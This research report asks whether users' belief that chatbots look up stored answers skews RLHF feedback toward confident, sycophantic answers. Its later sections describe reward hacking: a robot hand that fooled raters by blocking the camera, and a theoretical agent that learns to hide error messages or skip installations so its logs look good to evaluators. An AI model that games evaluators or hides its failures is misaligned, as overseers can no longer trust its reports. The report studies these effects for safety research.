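# How users' mental models of language models shape what feedback training rewards

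## How feedback training works, and where people's beliefs enter it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a product that a company builds around a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Companies train these models in several stages, one of which uses human judgement. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they picked. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Feedback training is the broader term for any training that makes a language model's answers score higher on a reward derived from people's judgements.

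People who judge an answer usually have some belief about where it came from. Many users think a chatbot finds a stored answer in a database or on the web and passes it on, a view this report calls the lookup belief. Someone who holds it might reasonably expect an answer to be short, certain and sourced, like an entry in a reference work, and might mark down an answer that isn't. If enough of those judgements reached training, models could come to sound surer than they should and agree too readily with their users. Whether any of this happens is an open question, and investigating it requires knowing how a language model arrives at an answer and how a person's choice between two answers changes the model.

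### Generating an answer and looking one up

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes a sequence of tokens as input and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

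P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose the input is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.05. Software that always picks the most likely token will write "Canberra" every time. To get more varied text, many products instead pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. They will write "Sydney" about once in twenty tries, and the wrong sentence will be just as fluent as the right one.

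The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that developers set during training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, they adjust the weights so that the model assigns a high probability to each token that comes next in a very large body of text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the result as an approximation of how language continues in a given context, rather than a table of ready-made completions. Facts that recur in the training text leave a compressed and imperfect trace in the weights. Models can reproduce famous passages word for word, so the idea that they store answers is partly right, but most output recombines patterns from many sources.

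A search-augmented model retrieves web pages while answering and writes its answer partly from them. Lambert's example of a question that calls for this is "Who is the president today?", since the weights reflect only text from before the end of training. The model generates a specially formatted request containing a search query. Separate software runs the search and inserts the results into the model's input. The model then goes on generating tokens as before, with the retrieved text now among the things that shape the probabilities. Retrieval changes the input, and the writing still happens token by token. A search-augmented model can therefore misreport a page it has retrieved, or attach a link to a claim that the page does not bear out. (Whether the cited page does bear out the claim is a property called citation support.)

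The same product can often answer with or without a web search. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, a help page for organisations, ChatGPT may choose to search depending on the question, or the user can select search by hand. OpenAI's general help page on web search says that responses using search "may include citations", which the user can open. Links that open are therefore decent evidence that a search took place. Missing links are only weak evidence that no search took place. A plain-text reference is even weaker evidence that one did, because a model can generate something that looks like a reference without retrieving anything. Lin cites *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit that exposed AI-generated citations to court cases that did not exist. Fluent prose doesn't help users tell whether a search took place, because the same generating step produces the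 prose in either case.

This makes the lookup belief harder to judge as right or wrong than it was a few years ago. Datta and Dickerson (2023) wrote in *Who's Thinking?* that dialogue tools "generate probabilistic outputs, not search results", but many current products generate probabilistic outputs from search results. A user who pictures a search is wrong if the answer came from the weights alone. If the product did run a search, the user is partly right, but the model still generated new text rather than retrieving stored sentences.

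### From one comparison to a changed model

After pretraining, a model mostly just continues the text it is given. When Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush and then fragments of web-page filler. Before feedback training begins, developers train such a model on example questions with good answers until it reliably responds in that form.

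Take the question of how old the University of Oxford is, and two answers that a model might produce.

- Answer A: "The University of Oxford dates from 1096."
- Answer B: "I'm not sure there is a single founding date. Teaching had begun by 1096 and grew quickly from 1167."

Answer A is a plain statement, with no wording that signals certainty or uncertainty. Answer B opens with a hedge, a phrase that signals uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure". B is also more historically accurate, because Oxford has no clear founding date.

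A person reads both answers and picks one. The person may be a rater, someone a company pays to compare or score answers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers in the September 2026 system card for two of its models. The person may also be an ordinary user, whose votes and thumbs up or down are called user feedback. Lambert describes interfaces that ask how strongly the person prefers one answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, though developers commonly reduce this to which answer the person preferred before training on it. The question, the two answers and the choice make up one item of preference data.

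Suppose the person picks A. They may have wanted a brief answer, or remembered 1096 from a guidebook. Or they may hold the lookup belief, and have taken A for a successful retrieval and B for a failed one. The preference data is identical in each case because it includes the choice but not the reason, so a belief about how chatbots work could get into training without anyone noticing. The choice also doesn't establish that A is true. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative on the screen.

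The next step is to train a reward model on many such items. A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra component, which turns a question and an answer into a single number, the reward. The standard way to connect rewards to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or 0.73. It thus predicts that 73 people in 100 would pick A. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 also give 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

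Training reverses this calculation, starting with people's choices and finding rewards that fit them. For each choice, the developers compute a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave to that choice. With the rewards above, a person who picked A adds a penalty of 0.31 and a person who picked B adds 1.31. The developers then adjust the reward model's weights to lower the average penalty. If 73 of 100 people pick the plain answer about Oxford, the best fit gives it a reward about 1 higher than the other answer's. The accuracy of either answer affects this result only to the extent that it influenced people's choices.

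A single pair of answers has little effect on the reward model. But the model has to fit people's choices on thousands of questions with one set of weights, so it learns to respond to features that the chosen answers share. If people tend to pass over answers with hedges, it may give a low reward to "I'm not sure" in reply to a medical question for which nobody compared answers. It could also learn a finer pattern, such as that people reject hedges on settled facts and prefer them on disputed ones. Which of these it learns depends on whether the people choosing made that distinction.

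The last step is to train the language model itself. It generates several answers to each of a large set of questions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make the tokens in high-reward answers more probable and those in low-reward answers less probable. This cycle then repeats. The reward model only approximates people's judgement, and a language model pushed hard enough will find answers that score well but that people would not like, so developers normally add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes towards high reward. When this pressure is stronger, a slight bias in the rewards can grow into a marked habit.

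Lin points out that RLHF changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so that habit would not be in a separate layer that someone could remove.

Human comparisons are one of several training signals. For mathematics and programming, developers can have software check whether an answer is correct and use the result as the reward, so a rater's beliefs about chatbots have no obvious way to affect it. In other cases, a second language model compares answers in place of a person, which would exclude the lookup belief only if that model had not learned similar tastes from people. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the preference data, but that data still records people's choices without their reasons.

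### Mental models, calibration and sycophancy

The lookup belief is an example of a mental model, a person's working idea, right or wrong, of how a system produces its results. Datta and Dickerson use the example of the button at a pedestrian crossing, which people press because they believe the signal will change sooner, though in many cities it does nothing. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, add that mental models guide what people do. In their example, a user who believes that a coding assistant cannot read files on a project's ignore list may therefore send confidential data to an outside company.

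They also warn that researchers use "mental model" and "folk theory" more or less interchangeably and study them with very different methods, including interviews, prediction tests and drawings. Results from different methods are hard to compare because a person who ticks "it searches a database" in a questionnaire might draw something else entirely.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence and about eighty of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Confidence can mean a probability that researchers read from the model's output or the certainty its wording conveys, and the two can differ. Hedges improve calibration only if they fall on the answers that are more likely to be wrong, so a model that opened every reply with "I'm not sure" would also be badly calibrated.

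Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. For example, a user writes that 17 times 6 is 112, and the model confirms it, though the answer is 102. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that the view can be implicit, as when a user asks why so-called experts lie about climate change. They exclude mistakes that a model would make without any cue from the user, which are failures of competence. The lookup belief could bear on sycophancy because someone who thinks the reply came from a reference source will take agreement as independent confirmation, and may rate it highly for that reason, not just because it is pleasant to read.

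### The hypothesis in five links

The proposed chain from belief to model behaviour has five links, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Many people hold the lookup belief. This is a claim about what people believe, and surveys and interviews can test it, provided the question makes clear whether the chatbot in question can search the web.
2. The belief changes how people judge answers. Here the claim is about preferences. It is not enough to find that believers like certain answers more, because believers may differ from other people in other ways. A better test would tell some participants that a system retrieves its answers and others that it generates them, and have both groups judge the same text.
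3. Those judgements reach training. That depends on who supplies the preference data and under what instructions. A rater with written guidelines and time to check facts may judge quite differently from a user glancing at a phone.
4. Training amplifies them. This is a claim about models. Researchers can test it by comparing a model before and after feedback training, or by varying the optimisation pressure and watching what changes.
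5. The resulting answers reinforce the belief. A user who keeps receiving certain, sourced answers meets little that conflicts with the idea of a lookup. Testing this would mean following people over time as they use models that answer in different styles.

The fourth link could hold even if the second were false. People might dislike hedges because they slow the reading down, or enjoy agreement because it flatters them, and training would amplify those preferences in the same way. Evidence that feedback training makes models overconfident or sycophantic is therefore not yet evidence that the lookup belief is the cause. The second link also needs checking separately for certainty, citations, length and agreement. The belief might well make people value citations more without affecting the length they want, since someone who imagines a library behind the chatbot could as easily expect a long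 answer as a short one.

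## What people think happens when they ask a chatbot a question

The most direct evidence on the lookup belief is a survey by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research. In August 2025 they polled 2,301 US adults, weighted the results to represent the country, and reported a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. One question was what actually happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT something. Respondents split as follows:

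- It looks up the exact answer in a database: 45%.
- It guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it learned: 28%.
- It follows a script of prewritten responses: 21%.
- A person in the background writes each answer: 6%.

After the pollsters released their full dataset, the education researcher Punya Mishra reanalysed it in *How do people think AI works?* (2026) and found that regular chatbot users answered almost the same way as everyone else, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing prediction. About 30% of the sample used chatbots at least sometimes. If those are the people Mishra counts as regular users, there were roughly 700 of them, and the margin of error for a group that size is closer to six points. Users could therefore be slightly better or worse informed than the public, but not dramatically so. Regular users' answers are also more relevant to feedback training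 than the whole sample's, because 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot and so had never given one a thumbs up.

The same respondents did much better on what chatbots are for, and about 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Asked how an AI system learns to write, 39% correctly said that it "read huge amounts of text", 33% thought programmers wrote down rules, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. Graduates and frequent users were more often right. So experience with chatbots goes along with knowing that they learned from text, but not with knowing how they use that text afterwards. These findings are compatible because someone can believe that the system read the whole web and now keeps a copy to consult.

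About half of the respondents (51%) knew that "hallucination" is the usual word for an AI system making something up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Non-users did better than users, 52% to 49%, but the gap is too small to mean much. The question partly tested vocabulary, since a person can know that chatbots invent things without knowing the term.

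### Problems with the question

Mishra counts only the answer about guessing words as correct. That is fair for a chatbot working from its weights alone, but none of the four answers describes one that searches the web first. Someone who had watched ChatGPT list the sites it was visiting had to choose between "database", which is roughly what a search engine consults, and "guessing", which leaves out the search. Some of the 45% who chose "database" may have been thinking of web search, but the survey data can't be used to count them.

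The wording may also have influenced people's answers. "Guessing" is an unflattering name for a process that often gives the right answer, so it could have put off people who understood it fairly well. "Exact" could have put off people who imagine a search followed by a summary. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no way to say that they didn't know. If everyone without an opinion picked an answer at random, each answer would get an equal share of the guesses. Only 6% chose the human writer, so guessing could account for at most roughly six points of any answer. That would still leave 39% for the database, well ahead of the rest. If people who don't know tend to pick whatever sounds familiar, however, guessing could account for more of the database's share, because a database probably sounds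 more familiar than next-word prediction.

Although 45% may overstate how many people are wrong about searching, more people than that may think a chatbot passes on stored text. The 21% who chose prewritten responses also think the text existed before anyone asked for it, and together with the database group they make up 66% of the sample.

The first misconception in Lin's *Six misconceptions about large language models* is that models "just" predict the next word. Lin objects to the word "just", accepting that next-token prediction accurately describes the mechanism but not that it fully describes what a product can do, particularly once developers have connected the model to a search engine or other tools. The other five misconceptions are that models can only produce the average of the internet, that they only repeat their training data, that they remember everything (or nothing) about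 their users, that RLHF is a removable filter, and that they either think like humans or understand nothing. Lin finds some truth in each one.

Lin distinguishes between information in the weights, information in the model's current input, and information in outside stores such as web pages or a saved user profile. This distinction is the most useful part of this for the survey. "It looks things up in a database" describes the outside stores reasonably well but the weights poorly. Lin cites a test in which adding retrieved text improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0% compared with the same model without it, so people who credit a search for a good answer may well be right.

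*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) has better questions, in a test for people learning how language models work. In one, a chatbot that can't search the web or look anything up gives a correct answer, and test-takers have to say what its model did. The right choice is that the model generated text that happened to match a fact. Two of the wrong choices are that it looked the answer up in an internal database and that it found the closest stored question and returned the answer saved with it. In another question, the same kind of chatbot cites a court case that doesn't exist, and one wrong choice is that it retrieved the wrong entry from its database. Because these chatbots can't search the web, someone who chooses a database answer can't be thinking of a web search. A national survey that used these questions would give a much cleaner estimate of the lookup belief than the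 45% figure.

### What people describe in their own words

Interviews can capture what multiple-choice questions leave out, but their samples are very small. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 ChatGPT users about privacy and had them draw what happens to their messages. Eighteen of the users fell into three groups.

Four participants thought of ChatGPT as magic, where a message goes in, something happens, and an answer comes out. One of them called it a black box and said she had never thought about it. Eight saw it as a "super searcher" that picks out keywords, searches the internet or a database taken from it, and combines what it finds. Six, all with technical backgrounds, gave roughly the technical account, in which a single trained model generates the reply word by word. Zhang and colleagues called this view the "stochastic parrot", a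 well-known phrase for systems that string words together by probability.

The proportions are close to Searchlight's, but with 19 people that could easily be chance. The content of the answers is more informative. Participants described a super searcher that does more than fetch an exact answer. One said it searches a database and then "they might try to combine the answer". Another expected rules that match keywords to databases, a third thought humans were involved, and a fourth believed that the stored material included other users' conversations. In the survey, most of these people would probably have chosen the database because no other option was closer. The lookup belief therefore covers at least two mental models, one in which the chatbot hands over a finished answer and one in which it writes a digest of what it found. People who hold different models may not want the same things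 from an answer.

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants what they thought happened to their messages afterwards. Eight thought the system used their input to gauge whether they were satisfied, and would learn to give more answers like the ones people rated highly, which is roughly how RLHF works. But some participants thought the system reused the old answers themselves. One suggested that human reviewers might mark past responses as good or bad and decide whether to use them again. On that view, a thumbs up approves one stored answer for reuse, but in feedback training it slightly changes how the model answers in general.

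A participant's belief can also come from what is on the screen. In March 2023, Capra and Arguello gave ten university students a web page with Bing search results on the left and a chat window running an OpenAI model on the right (*How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, 2023). The model received whatever the students typed into the search box, but not the search results. When asked where the replies came from, several students still said that the chat was summarising the results beside it. One assumed that it drew on "the same sort of resources" as the search engine, another compared it to the short answers that Google shows above its links, and two others had no idea where the replies came from.

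They were wrong, but the inference was sensible because the page showed the two side by side and sent both the same query. It would have been nearly right for a product that feeds search results to the model.

The way people use chatbots probably encourages them to compare chatbots with search engines. In *Close encounters of the AI kind*, Rainie (2025) reported that 51% of American users of language models said they mainly used them for personal, informal learning, about twice the share who said work. A Pew Research Center survey found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, and that people mainly use them to search for information, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). Someone who asks ChatGPT the same questions they used to type into Google has little reason to suppose that it works differently.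 This evidence is only circumstantial, though, since plenty of people use search engines without any view of how those work either.

### Expecting mistakes from a lookup

Although nearly half the public thinks a chatbot looks up exact answers, the public on the whole doesn't trust it. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), who worked for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, three months before Searchlight did. Of those surveyed, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% never. Majorities thought that it at least sometimes gets facts wrong and makes up things that don't exist. Only 11% called its results very trustworthy. Users and non-users were about equally aware of mistakes, but respondents who called themselves very familiar with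 the technology had 2.64 times the odds of saying that mistakes were frequent, compared with those unfamiliar with it.

"Generative AI" covers more than chatbots, and some respondents may have been thinking of flawed images. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 7% of people surveyed said images and videos were the first technology that came to mind when they thought about AI, and 8% said robots or science fiction. But flawed images don't easily explain the answers to the questions about wrong facts and invented things.

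Kelley and colleagues also asked respondents to write about whether, why and how they check results. Of 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. The 75% may be too high, because the question came straight after two about how often AI makes mistakes and of what kind, which would remind people that they ought to check. "Checking" also included reading an answer through for grammar and tone. Only 25% mentioned comparing answers with other sources, and 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, a habit that won't catch a plausible error on an unfamiliar subject. Finally, these are self-reports, which may not match how often people are observed opening a citation.

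Even with a large discount, many people evidently expect errors, and some of them must also hold the lookup belief. They can hold both beliefs by attributing the errors to the sources the AI looks up. One respondent to Kelley and colleagues called AI notoriously inaccurate because it was "getting information from Reddit" and similar sites where anyone can post. Another believed AI tools "because they provide responses from existing data available on the web", and so never checked the answers. A third trusted the answers because the system had access to the entire internet. All three imagine roughly the same process but differ in how much they trust the internet.

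(The survey had opened with a definition of generative AI as something that "creates new content based on patterns it has learned". Reading that was evidently not enough to dislodge the idea of a lookup, at least for these respondents.)

The students in the chat-and-search experiment show the same combination. The one who compared the chat to Google's short answers also said she didn't trust it, partly because she was already sceptical of "all those sources online". Another thought the chat had taken its main ideas from the websites on the page, but trusted it less than the search because Siri and Alexa "mess up". Capra and Arguello note that their participants were practised at evaluating sources, so other users may be less careful.

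The comparison with Siri suggests another explanation, that people don't always have one consistent mental model. *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024) describes students who played a game in which they guessed whether ChatGPT would answer questions correctly. Depending on the question, they compared it to an advanced Alexa, a search engine or a calculator. One reasoned that it might lack recent research because nobody could know what had been published since. On a mathematics question, one student said that calculators had been able to get such answers for years. Another, who had thought there was no chance of a mistake, found it "very shocking" when ChatGPT got the question wrong. The study calls this a pastiche model, a term from earlier psychology for a mental model made of several pictures that may not agree. Adults who answer "database" in a survey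 may also have several pictures and report only the one that the question brought to mind.

Believing that a chatbot looks up answers does seem to affect which mistakes people expect. A lookup can return something out of date, copied from an unreliable site, or meant for a different question, but it shouldn't return a court case that never existed. People do learn about that kind of error, usually by running into it, as one of Kelley and colleagues' respondents had after receiving references that didn't exist. But they have to learn it as an exception, whereas someone who pictures a model generating text would expect it from the start.

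This weakens the hypothesis's link between the belief and trust. Mishra worries that people who think AI looks up verified facts will place unwarranted trust in it. That is plausible, but Mishra added the word "verified", which wasn't in the survey answer. The reanalysis also doesn't compare how much the database group and the prediction group trusted AI. People who believe AI looks up answers might trust an answer about as much as they trust the source they think it came from.

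### Warnings and teaching

Most chatbots already display a line saying that they can make mistakes, but people don't much like it. Kelley and colleagues showed respondents sample explanations and notices and asked them to highlight phrases they found helpful or unhelpful. In one notice, "AI can make mistakes" drew 1.5 favourable marks for every unfavourable one, while the next phrase, "Verify the results", drew 4.0. Respondents generally preferred advice they could act on, along with statements that the technology was improving and that their feedback would help. Kelley and colleagues conclude that companies should avoid vague, repeated warnings and tell people how to check results, although they acknowledge that new users may need more reminding.

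That finding shows only which notices people like. Nobody in the exercise had to check anything afterwards, so the notices people preferred may not be the ones that work. Neither kind of notice corrects the belief that chatbots look up their answers, because "Verify the results" makes just as much sense to someone who thinks the chatbot copied its answer from a bad website. Some respondents wanted to know where generative AI gets its information, which a line under a text box won't explain.

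Teaching people how the models work is the obvious alternative, but the results have been mixed. Lincroft and colleagues gave 61 people with no formal background in AI one of two interactive tutorials each. PatchLens, which the researchers built, shows a model's provisional predictions at each stage of its computation and lets learners copy part of that computation from one prompt into another. Transformer Explainer, an established tool, takes learners through the components of a smaller model. On a 13-question test afterwards, the PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group averaged 8.66. The uncertainty range for the difference ran from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so the result doesn't establish which tool teaches more.

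The study provides some evidence about which lessons are hard. The PatchLens group's three weakest topics included the difference between a model producing an answer and retrieving one, and the difference between a model sounding confident and being correct. These were also among the topics where participants most overrated their own understanding. Only one question covered retrieval and two covered confidence, so this is suggestive at best. The study also had no test beforehand and no group without a tutorial, so it can't show how much either group learned. Still, the PatchLens group had trouble with the idea of retrieval even though its members had at least a moderate interest in how such tools work and had just completed a tutorial on the subject.

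Other studies that Lincroft and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, people who used Transformer Explainer answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who had read blog posts or watched videos. In another, interactive lessons improved understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation, but scores on language models fell in every group, including one that had no lesson. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short-term AI literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. A course could teach people how a system works without changing how they judge its answers.

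It is also hard to decide what to teach. Lincroft and colleagues observe that learners study a model but then go back to using a product built around one, where developer instructions, retrieved text and an interface come between what they type and the model. A learner who has come to believe that chatbots never look anything up will be wrong the next time theirs searches the web. They would be better off knowing that the model writes every answer, sometimes with search results in its input.

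## How a belief about the system changes the judgement of an answer

In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using feedback from people who watched it on video. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

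The people giving feedback knew they wanted the robot to grasp the object, but they mistakenly thought it had and rewarded it. The reward applied to what the robot had actually done, so training reinforced blocking the camera's view. The second link of the hypothesis needs a similar mechanism. Someone judging a chatbot's answer sees only the text and has to guess how it was produced. A person with the lookup belief may assume the chatbot found the answer by searching, and reward it for a search that never happened.

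The comparison is inexact because the robot's evaluators misread particular clips, and better visual cues could correct those mistakes. Someone who believes that a language model looks up its answers brings that belief to every answer, and the wording of an answer may never contradict it.

### Feedback on behaviour that people can't see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of partial observability, where evaluators see only part of what a system does. In one of their examples, users of ChatGPT with web access click thumbs up or down without seeing the pages that the system read.

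Earlier theoretical work on RLHF assumed that people compare two behaviours by their actual value. Lang and colleagues assume that a person sees only some evidence of each behaviour, such as a log or a finished answer. The person forms a belief about what might have happened, as a set of possibilities with probabilities, and averages the value of those possibilities. Their choice then follows a version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

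P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(vA − vB)))

Here vA is the value the person expects A to have, given their belief, and β is how reliably they choose the option they think is better. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the option they think is better. The formula doesn't include A's actual value, so a developer who trains on these choices in the standard way recovers each behaviour's apparent value, and the trained system learns whatever looks best to the evaluators.

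The apparent value can be too high or too low. Lang and colleagues call the excess the overestimation error and the shortfall the underestimation error. They then define two ways for a policy (a system's rule for choosing what to do) to go wrong in comparison with some reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and a higher apparent value.
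- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but a lower actual value.

A system that deceptively inflates its performance benefits by making people overestimate it. Overjustification keeps people from underestimating the system, but its drawbacks outweigh that benefit. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

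Their main theorem assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same evidence and that the developer has unlimited preference data. Under these assumptions, a policy that is best by apparent value but not by actual value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best by actual value but not by apparent value. The result also covers methods that train a language model directly on preference data, because they fit the same choices.

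In one example, an AI agent has to install two software packages, and the evaluator sees only a log. For the second package, the agent can run the installation normally, run it with an option that hides error messages, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. When evaluators think hidden failures are unlikely, the agent learns to hide them. In simulations, the agent switched to a normal installation at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted. The simulated evaluators valued the same outcomes throughout, so changing their belief about what a missing log entry meant was enough to change what the agent learned.

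More suspicion isn't always better. In another example, a normal installation leaves nothing in the log if it succeeds. Evaluators who trust the agent assume the empty log means success, so the agent learns to skip the installation. Sceptical evaluators assume the agent skipped it, so the agent learns to produce a long log that they would rather not read. A chatbot might similarly attach five references to an undisputed date to satisfy a reader who would otherwise doubt it. Teaching people to distrust chatbots could therefore make their feedback worse in a different way.

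Lang and colleagues also consider an evaluator who knows exactly how the system tends to behave and reasons perfectly about the consequences. This evaluator could give correct feedback without seeing anything, by working out the policy's average value. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that no such person exists, but the case shows that in their model an accurate enough idea of the system can make up for a poor view of what it did on any one occasion.

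All of this comes from proofs and from simulations with artificial evaluators. They show that a false belief can distort what training rewards, but not whether the lookup belief does, or by how much.

### A worked example

Apart from the share of lookup believers, every input in this example is invented.

Suppose people compare a plain statement with the same statement plus a hedge. Each person's utility for an answer is 4 times the probability they assign to it being correct, plus any extra value they see in it, and β is 1. Someone with the lookup belief takes the plain answer as a sign of a successful search and the hedged one as a sign of a poor match. Someone who expects generated text knows that a model can sound sure of anything, so they think both answers are equally likely to be correct, but they give the hedge an extra value of 0.4.

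| | Lookup believer | Expects generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that the plain answer is correct | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perceived chance that the hedged answer is correct | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Utility of the plain answer | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Utility of the hedged answer | 1.6 | 2.4 + 0.4 = 2.8 |
| Difference (plain minus hedged) | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Chance of picking the plain answer | 88% | 40% |

Now suppose that 45% of the people choosing are lookup believers, which was the share of the public that picked the database in the Searchlight survey. The plain answer then wins this share of comparisons:

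0.45 × 0.881 + 0.55 × 0.401 = 0.617, or 61.7%

A reward model fitted to many such choices would score the plain answer higher by ln(0.617 / 0.383), or about 0.48.

Most people in the example (55%) lean towards the hedge, but only slightly, whereas lookup believers strongly prefer the plain answer, and their strength of preference outweighs the majority. The gap of 0.48 doesn't describe anyone's actual preference, since the two groups have gaps of 2.0 and −0.4. The reward model can't separate them because the preference data doesn't include what anybody believed. (How much a gap of 0.48 would change a language model depends on the optimisation pressure.)

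With these utilities, the plain answer wins more than half the time once lookup believers make up about 21% of the people choosing. The result is more sensitive to how likely they think a hedged answer is to be correct. If they gave it a 0.7 chance instead of 0.4, the plain answer would win only 53% of comparisons, and the gap would shrink to about 0.125. Surveys can estimate how many people hold the lookup belief, but not the chance they give a hedged answer, which nobody has measured.

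The example also changes two things at once, because only one group values the warning. Without that extra value of 0.4, people who expect generated text would be indifferent, and the plain answer would win 67% of the time. The extra value therefore doesn't produce the preference for plain answers and, if anything, makes it look smaller.

The two answers make the same claim, so they are equally likely to be correct. Suppose the real chance is 0.6. If we ignore the value of the warning, each answer is worth 2.4, so lookup believers overestimate the plain answer by 1.2 and underestimate the hedged one by 0.8. If these people were the only evaluators, a model that stopped hedging would increase both its overestimation error and its apparent value. That meets the definition of deceptive inflation, even though the model's claims would be as accurate as before.

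If a model is well calibrated, its hedged answers are wrong more often than its other answers, so a reader who knows nothing else has good reason to trust them less. But it is a mistake to prefer the same claim without the hedge, because removing the hedge doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

### Correcting for what evaluators believe

If false beliefs distort feedback, a developer who knew those beliefs might be able to correct for them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting feedback to the behaviour the evaluator thought had occurred. If someone approves of the robot hand because it seems to grasp the ball, training would treat the approval as a preference for grasping and wouldn't reward the robot for being in front of the ball.

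In the earlier paper, Lang and colleagues ran a small test of this idea by simulating four versions of the software installation problem. Standard training failed to find the best policy in any of them, while training that took the evaluators' beliefs into account found it in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't contain enough information to identify the best policy.

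Those simulations required a probability for every sequence of events that could have produced a log. Lang and Forré think it unrealistic that people reason this way about a complicated system, so they assume that people think in terms of features, which are broad properties such as whether an answer is correct. They calculate a person's judgement by multiplying how strongly the person believes each feature is present by how much the person likes it, then adding the results.

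In the invented example, lookup believers' utilities for the two answers differ by 2.0, and the chances they assign to each answer being correct differ by 0.5. A developer who knew those perceived chances could correct for the belief by dividing 2.0 by 0.5 to recover the true weight on correctness, which is 4. Both answers actually have a 0.6 chance of being correct, so applying that weight to the real chances gives a reward gap of 0 instead of 2.0.

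This works only if the evaluators' beliefs differ enough between answers to separate the features. People who expect generated text gave both answers the same chance of being correct, so the developer can infer from their choices how much they value a warning, but not how much they value correctness. More choices between the same two answers wouldn't help. The developer would need pairs in which these people thought one answer was more likely to be correct. Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean what the feedback leaves undetermined, and Lang and Forré call a belief model "complete" when there is no ambiguity. Lang and colleagues prove that in that case, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

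The bigger practical difficulty is finding out what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré don't require an exact model of those beliefs, only one that "covers" them, meaning it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true beliefs allow. They suggest building it from the internal representations of foundation models (large models trained on broad data, including language models), in the hope that human concepts correspond to simple combinations of what those models represent. They haven't tested this, as their paper contains no experiments.

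For the lookup belief, a developer could start by asking raters how they think the system produces its answers. That would be crude, because people who say "database" may mean different things and may read a hedge differently. It might be easier to use the approach that worked for the robot hand and have the interface show whether the system ran a search and what it found, so that people have less to guess.

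Lang and Forré also cite evidence that this kind of error occurs with real people and language models. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that models could mislead people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' work on questions and programming tasks. The evidence doesn't show that these people also had false ideas about how a language model works.

### Experiments on beliefs and ratings

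Several experiments have measured or changed people's beliefs about a conversational system and then looked at how those people rated it. None is about the lookup belief itself.

Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024), in *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, analysed 188 conversations between 63 people and a system that answered questions about business travel expenses. Each participant used one of three versions of the system. One returned the stored text that best matched the question, one led the user through a fixed series of questions, and one adapted to how the user wrote. Before starting, participants rated eight expectations, such as that a chatbot understands only keywords or asks many questions before it answers.

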